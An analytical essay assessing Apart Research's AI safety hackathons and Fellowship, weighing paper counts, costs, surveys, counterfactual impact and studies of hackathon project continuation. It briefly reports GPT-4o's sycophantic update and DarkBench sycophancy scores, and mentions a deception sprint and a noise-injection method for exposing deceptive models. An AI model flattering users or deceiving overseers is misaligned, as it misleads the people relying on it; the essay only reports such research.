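ICLR gave the paper an oral presentation in 2025, which it offers to only a small share of papers. Outside Apart, Liu, Jing and colleagues, most of them at China People's Police University, have since published an extended version, *DarkBench+*, at AAAI, another major AI conference. The original scores soon went out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users so heavily. In DarkBench, GPT-4o had a sycophancy rate of 16%, slightly above average, and Claude 3 Opus had a rate of only 1%, although VentureBeat's *Darkness rising* reported that GPT-4o had the lowest rate.

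According to the contribution statement in the first DarkBench report, Jinsuk Park programmed and ran the experiments, while Esben Kran designed the analysis, reviewed the literature and wrote the report. Kran and Angela Lu, who worked for the event's sponsor, were sensibly barred from judging the project or receiving prize money. DarkBench shows that a weekend is long enough to start a good project. It is much weaker evidence that an open call uncovers ideas Apart would otherwise have missed, because Kran is the head of Apart and could have pursued the idea anyway.

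### Does peer review settle the question of quality?

Doubts about the quality of sprint research go back to Apart's early years. Renan Araujo, who had run a sprint on AI governance for about 30 people, gave Apart $5,000 in 2023 because it seemed a good way to find talent. In a comment on Apart's grant application, Araujo was less sure about the research and wanted someone with more technical knowledge to assess it. Araujo also worried that Apart might be overemphasizing publishing work of modest quality, but acknowledged that conferences and journals would provide outside feedback.

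Kran replied that judges had generally been pleasantly surprised by what teams achieved in the time, and defended publishing as a way to develop research, saying it gives a team a deadline and leads to code, talks and a public preprint as well as a paper. In a later application, Apart Research listed peer review among its safeguards against choosing unimportant topics.

Peer review is a useful check, but it covers only a small and unusual group of projects. Reviewers never see the reports that teams abandon, and months of work and new co-authors may have completely changed a project before they see the follow-up paper. A good paper is therefore weak evidence about the typical weekend report, which Araujo was asking about.

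Workshops usually review papers more lightly than main conferences do, and many accept unfinished work. The noise-injection team was accepted first at a workshop and then at a main conference, and the first acceptance should carry less weight than the second. By late 2024, Apart Research counted 13 peer-reviewed papers, with six main-conference papers and nine workshop acceptances. These add up to 15, possibly because some papers appeared at both. The total also covers the Fellowship's work in general, so it isn't a count of follow-up papers.

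Acceptance at a main conference doesn't settle how well a method works. NeurIPS accepted the noise-injection paper before the UK institute published its less encouraging results. The reviewers had no obvious reason to reject the paper, since the effect was real in the models the team had tested. How far the method could be trusted became clear only when researchers with an incentive to make detection difficult tested it on their own models. Outside tests like this are better evidence on Araujo's question about quality than a list of venues, but researchers run them for only a few papers.

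### The projects nobody followed

These projects are all known because they went well. The deception sprint that produced the noise-injection project had 20 other final entries, and a fair estimate of the format's success would have to include their outcomes. Still, the cases show that a weekend pilot can lead to a main-conference paper, and that the weekend is a small part of the work.

It's unclear whether the papers would have existed without Apart. The sprint probably made a large difference for some people, such as Tice, who came from biology, and Quirke, who came from IT, because neither had an obvious route to publishing AI research. But the commenter on the noise project had already suggested adding noise to a model's surroundings to expose deception, so another group might have arrived at a similar method. In that case, the sprint would have changed who did the research or how soon,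 but not whether it was done.

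## What the counts, surveys and comparative studies show

Apart has published running totals since 2023, so readers can compare its successes with the number of attempts. In November 2025, JaimeRV reported 45 hackathons, 485 research reports, 105 fellows, 22 peer-reviewed papers and 30 placements at more than 20 organisations. By October 2026, Apart Research's *About* page listed more than 1,700 projects and more than 60 publications.

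| | 2023 | Late 2024 | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprints | 13 | 20+ | 45 | 50+ |
| Participants | 900+ | 2,100+ | 5,000+ | 8,700+ |
| Projects or reports | 168 | 350+ | 485 | 1,700+ |
| Papers | not given | 13 peer-reviewed | 22 peer-reviewed | 60+ "publications" |
| New participants per new project | 5 | 7 | 21 | 3 |

The bottom row, calculated from Apart's rounded figures, suggests that Apart changed how it counts projects. Between late 2024 and November 2025 it added one report for every 21 participants, and over the next 11 months it added one project for every three. The events can't easily explain that change. The January 2026 sprint had about seven participants per project, and the September sprint that Schipper judged had about four sign-ups per entry. The November count probably left out many submissions that the later one includes. Apart defines neither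 figure, so the rise from 485 to 1,700 is poor evidence that output more than tripled in a year.

The label on the papers changed too. "Publications" can include preprints that have not passed peer review, as well as work by Apart's own research staff. The November figure of 22 was also out of date. Apart Research had given the same total in its mid-2025 funding appeal, but JaimeRV listed five later papers, one at the main NeurIPS conference and four at its workshops.

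### From reports to papers

The ratio of 22 papers to 485 reports is 4.5%, but this isn't the chance that a weekend report becomes a paper, because papers lag behind sprints and some didn't begin at one. The noise-injection paper came about a year and a half after its sprint. The same 22 papers are equal to 6.3% of the 350 reports that existed in late 2024, and 13% of the 168 from 2023. To find the real rate, Apart would have to take every report from one year and record what became of it.

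Teams that reach the Fellowship publish far more often. In 2024 Apart supported more than 70 fellows on 25 projects, or nearly three per team. If teams were always about that size, 105 fellows formed roughly 37 teams, and 22 papers would be about six for every ten teams. Most projects therefore stop before the Fellowship, which has few places, rather than during it.

### What a paper costs

Apart's cost figures differ by a factor of ten because they cover different things.

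| Date | Apart's figure | Cost per paper or person |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Direct costs of a paper | $7,266 per paper |
| Mid-2025 | $100,000 for four papers | $25,000 per paper |
| Mid-2025 | Annual budget of $954,800, with a goal of 10 to 15 papers | $64,000 to $95,000 per paper |
| November 2025 | $12,500 for a hackathon of 300 people | $42 per person |

The lowest figure covers computing, conference travel and staff support for the team. It leaves out general running costs and the sprints through which Apart found the team. Apart did not itemise the $25,000. Dividing the whole budget by the number of papers overstates the cost of each one, because the budget also pays for sprints and for training people who never publish. The cost of one more paper probably lies between these extremes, and depends on whether Apart already has the staff to support another team.

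The hackathon figure leaves out much of what goes into a sprint. Sponsors put up more than $20,000 in prizes for a single event in November 2025, and Apart's partners give each team $400 of computing. An even larger omission is the participants' time. If 300 people each work for 20 hours, they put in 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Apart spends little on this time, but the field loses out if those people would otherwise have done something useful for AI safety. Most newcomers would probably have spent the weekend on something unrelated.

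### What participants say

Participants clearly enjoy the sprints. In 2023, Apart Research's funding application *Six-month support for a Program Manager* reported a satisfaction score of 8.7 out of 10 and "a self-reported 9.15% increase" in the probability of a career in AI safety. It is unclear whether the increase is in percentage points or relative to the starting probability. Someone who began at 40% would rise to about 49% in the first case and to less than 44% in the second.

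Apart Research reported an average score of 8.9 by late 2024, but participants gave the sprints only 5.7 out of 10 for their effect on the decision to pursue an AI safety career. The lower score is more informative, because people can enjoy a weekend that doesn't affect their career plans. But it may understate the effect, since someone who had already chosen the career would have to give a low score however useful the event was. Apart didn't report the number of respondents or the response rate, and it had no comparison group. The people who liked the event most may also have been the most likely to respond.

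### Would they have succeeded anyway?

The main difficulty with Apart's success stories is that someone who attends a hackathon and later gets a research position at Oxford, for example, might have done equally well without Apart. A prospective donor raised this problem, asking, "How do I know the success is counterfactual?"

Apart Research argued that a peer-reviewed paper is often critical to a research career, and that the people it supports would be less likely to produce one alone. To support the first claim, it reported that fellows had spent most of their job interviews discussing their Apart project. It conceded that evidence for the second claim was "harder to come by" and relied on fellows' belief that they could not have done as well without help.

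The answer is plausible for people with no other route to a mentor. But Apart picks its fellows from people who have already done well at a sprint, and they are more likely than others to succeed even without the programme. Comparing fellows with other sprint participants would therefore exaggerate the programme's effect.

Apart could get a better estimate from its own records by comparing teams that narrowly won a fellowship place with teams that narrowly missed one. Judges' scores are imprecise enough that luck decides many of these close cases, so the two groups should be similar in ability. If the winners publish much more over the next two years, much of the difference is due to the Fellowship. Both groups would be small, and Apart would have to follow the teams it turned down.

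Apart has struggled to track even the people it helped. In 2023 a donor advised Apart to track participants' careers, and Esben Kran replied that it had lacked the capacity to track everyone, so its data were "not comprehensive". More than two years later, JaimeRV wrote that Apart had kept limited data on participants at local sites and was working to improve this. The 30 placements may therefore be an undercount, but they may also include people who would have found similar jobs anyway.

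Individual accounts show how Apart can help, though not how often it does. Luke Marks, who became a research fellow at Anthropic, credited the Fellowship with "1.5–2 years of counterfactual career progress". Zainab Ali Majid moved from digital forensics to founding a company, Asymmetric Security, and traced all of that work back to Apart. Nora Petrova said that the hackathons led to an application to LASR Labs, a research programme in London, where Petrova co-wrote a workshop paper. Apart and LASR Labs could both count Petrova as a success, so adding up different organisations' totals would count some careers twice.

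Apart's report on the ten fellows who came from the Code Red hackathon accounts for all ten, which makes it more useful than a list of successes. About six months after the event, six were moving from technology or cybersecurity into AI safety and four were still studying. However, the ten were a small, selected group of the participants, and the six who were moving into AI safety had not necessarily found jobs in it.

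### One hub in detail

The fullest account of a local site is from Bogotá, one of 17 hubs in a 2026 sprint for Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. A political scientist who had never attended a hackathon organised the hub and wrote the account, which ends with an appeal for funding.

Thirty-three people arrived at the Bogotá hub on Friday, most of them new to AI safety research, and 25 of them submitted a report. Their 11 projects won four of the 13 recognitions that Apart announced among 216 submissions. That count slightly overstates how well the hub did, because the organisers had reserved three of the six winning places for Latin America. The judges' scores allow a fairer comparison. Four of Bogotá's 11 projects scored in the top 10% of all submissions, compared with none of New Delhi's 21.

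The organiser believed Bogotá was the only hub with expert mentors available all weekend, which may have helped. But 179 people applied, so the 33 who came may also have been unusually keen. Eleven projects are too few to separate these explanations.

The hub cost about $3,430, or $104 per person and $310 per report. That paid for food, a rented house and some travel, but not the organiser's time or the prizes and judging, which Apart handled centrally. The organiser, who had to fit outreach, mentoring and follow-up around a full-time job, said money was not the main constraint. People wanted to keep working after the weekend, but nobody had enough time to support them. Apart was still choosing whom to take further when the organiser wrote, so the account covers the quality of the weekend's work but not its later effects.

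Renan Araujo's 2023 sprint offers limited evidence of those effects. Some participants were alumni of a camp for Brazilian students. One of these alumni had drifted away from AI governance, returned to it through the sprint, and used the resulting project to win a fellowship elsewhere. If the sprint made the difference, one known success among 30 people would be a good result for an inexpensive weekend.

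### Do hackathon projects die young?

The open-source developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds (Zac-HD) wrote in *EA Hackathon Projects* that "almost all projects started at hackathons die young", because teams have other priorities or because users never needed the idea. Hatfield-Dodds was advising people at an effective altruism hackathon, not one of Apart's, and recommended fixing problems in existing open-source software, which already has users and maintainers and teaches newcomers how serious projects work.

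Studies of ordinary hackathons largely support the claim. Erin Hoffman examined 73 student hackathons from autumn 2017 for *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events*, a collection edited by Pe-Than and Nolte (2018). Teams submitted 4,637 projects, 2,506 of which had public code on GitHub. Hoffman counted a project as continued if anyone changed its code after the organisers announced the winners. By that measure, 11.5% of all projects continued, or 21.2% of those with public code.

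These continuation rates could be too low, because Hoffman could not see work on private code and finished collecting data in January 2018, only weeks after the last events. They could also be too high, because correcting a typing error was enough for a project to count as continued. Rates ranged from zero at eight hackathons to 32.4% at the best one.

Outsiders often cannot find the code for hackathon projects. In *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?*, Falk, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 193,353 projects from Devpost, a site where hackathon teams post their work. About half linked to code on GitHub, and the researchers could still access the code for 75,995 projects, or 39% of the total.

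Mahmoud, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *One-off Events?*, used a database of open-source software to check whether code from 22,183 hackathon projects was reused. Team members had created 581,579 code files during the events, and exact copies of 28.8% of these files later appeared in other projects. The method misses any copy that someone altered even slightly, so it underestimates reuse.

The reuse was less widespread than that percentage suggests. *The Secret Life of Hackathon Code* (Imam, Dey and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the same data, reported that almost 60% of projects had none of their code reused. More than half of the reused files appeared only in small projects, and fewer than a tenth appeared in more than one project. Some of the copying may be team members moving their own work.

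Mahmoud and colleagues also surveyed hackathon participants. Most were satisfied with their project but unlikely to continue it. Around 30% said they had reused an idea from the hackathon, a kind of reuse that a search for copied code would miss. Fewer than 3% of the people contacted gave usable answers, so the 30% figure is only a rough guide.

Work from some hackathons continues for longer. *Computational Diplomacy* (2024) examined events devoted to the United Nations' development goals and found that average activity on the resulting code declined slowly over at least 700 days, though a few busy projects can sustain such an average even when most others stop. *Hacktive Matter* (2025) describes hackathons whose organisers planned for continuation by holding several online meetings after each event. It reports that former participants kept up the momentum at their home universities, but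 there was no similar event without meetings for comparison.

Follow-up meetings cannot help a team that has lost interest. The sociologist Peter Müller, who studied seven hackathons by taking part in them, described a winning team that the host company invited to continue. The collaboration failed because the members wanted technical challenges, and the longer project "suddenly appeared to be plain work".

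All this evidence concerns software, and a research report can succeed without anyone working on its code again. If a team finds that a popular safety test gives misleading results, other researchers can act on the finding after reading a few pages. Team members can also use what they learned in other work, as Philip Quirke did after a weekend that produced almost nothing. A continuation rate of 11.5% would therefore be a poor measure of a sprint's value.

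The reply works only if somebody reads the report or the author goes on to do something useful. Apart could check whether reports are read by counting how often outside researchers cite or build on them, including those whose teams never entered the Fellowship, but its published totals don't include such a count. Zac-HD's advice also has a drawback, because fixing existing software reliably brings a small benefit but seldom tests a new research question.

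### Many small grants or a few large ones

Research on science funding compares breadth and depth more directly. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) examined university researchers in three disciplines who held grants from a Canadian government funder, comparing the size of each researcher's funding with the number of papers and citations that followed over four years. Researchers with more money had somewhat more impact, but larger grants produced less impact per dollar. Fortin and Currie concluded that funders should support a wide variety of researchers instead of concentrating money on an elite.

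*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, with similarly accomplished scientists who held grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI funded people for years at a time, tolerated early failure and let them change direction, while the NIH grants had shorter review cycles and goals fixed in advance. The HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and were more likely to explore new lines of research.

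The two findings are compatible, since a funder could give many researchers modest grants that last a long time. Both are harder to apply to weekend projects, because every scientist in the two studies was already established, with a laboratory or research programme to spend the money on. Even the smallest Canadian grants supported continuing research, while a sprint lasts a weekend and costs Apart about $42 per person. Work below some minimum size may produce nothing usable, so diminishing returns on larger grants don't imply that the smallest possible project gives the best value.

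Azoulay and colleagues' result is more relevant to what Apart does after the weekend. The institute chose people with strong records and gave them time to try things that might fail, whereas Apart chooses people on two days' work and gives them several months to write a paper, which favours questions with fairly predictable answers. Neither study included newcomers, so neither can show whether a sprint is a good way to choose whom to support for longer.
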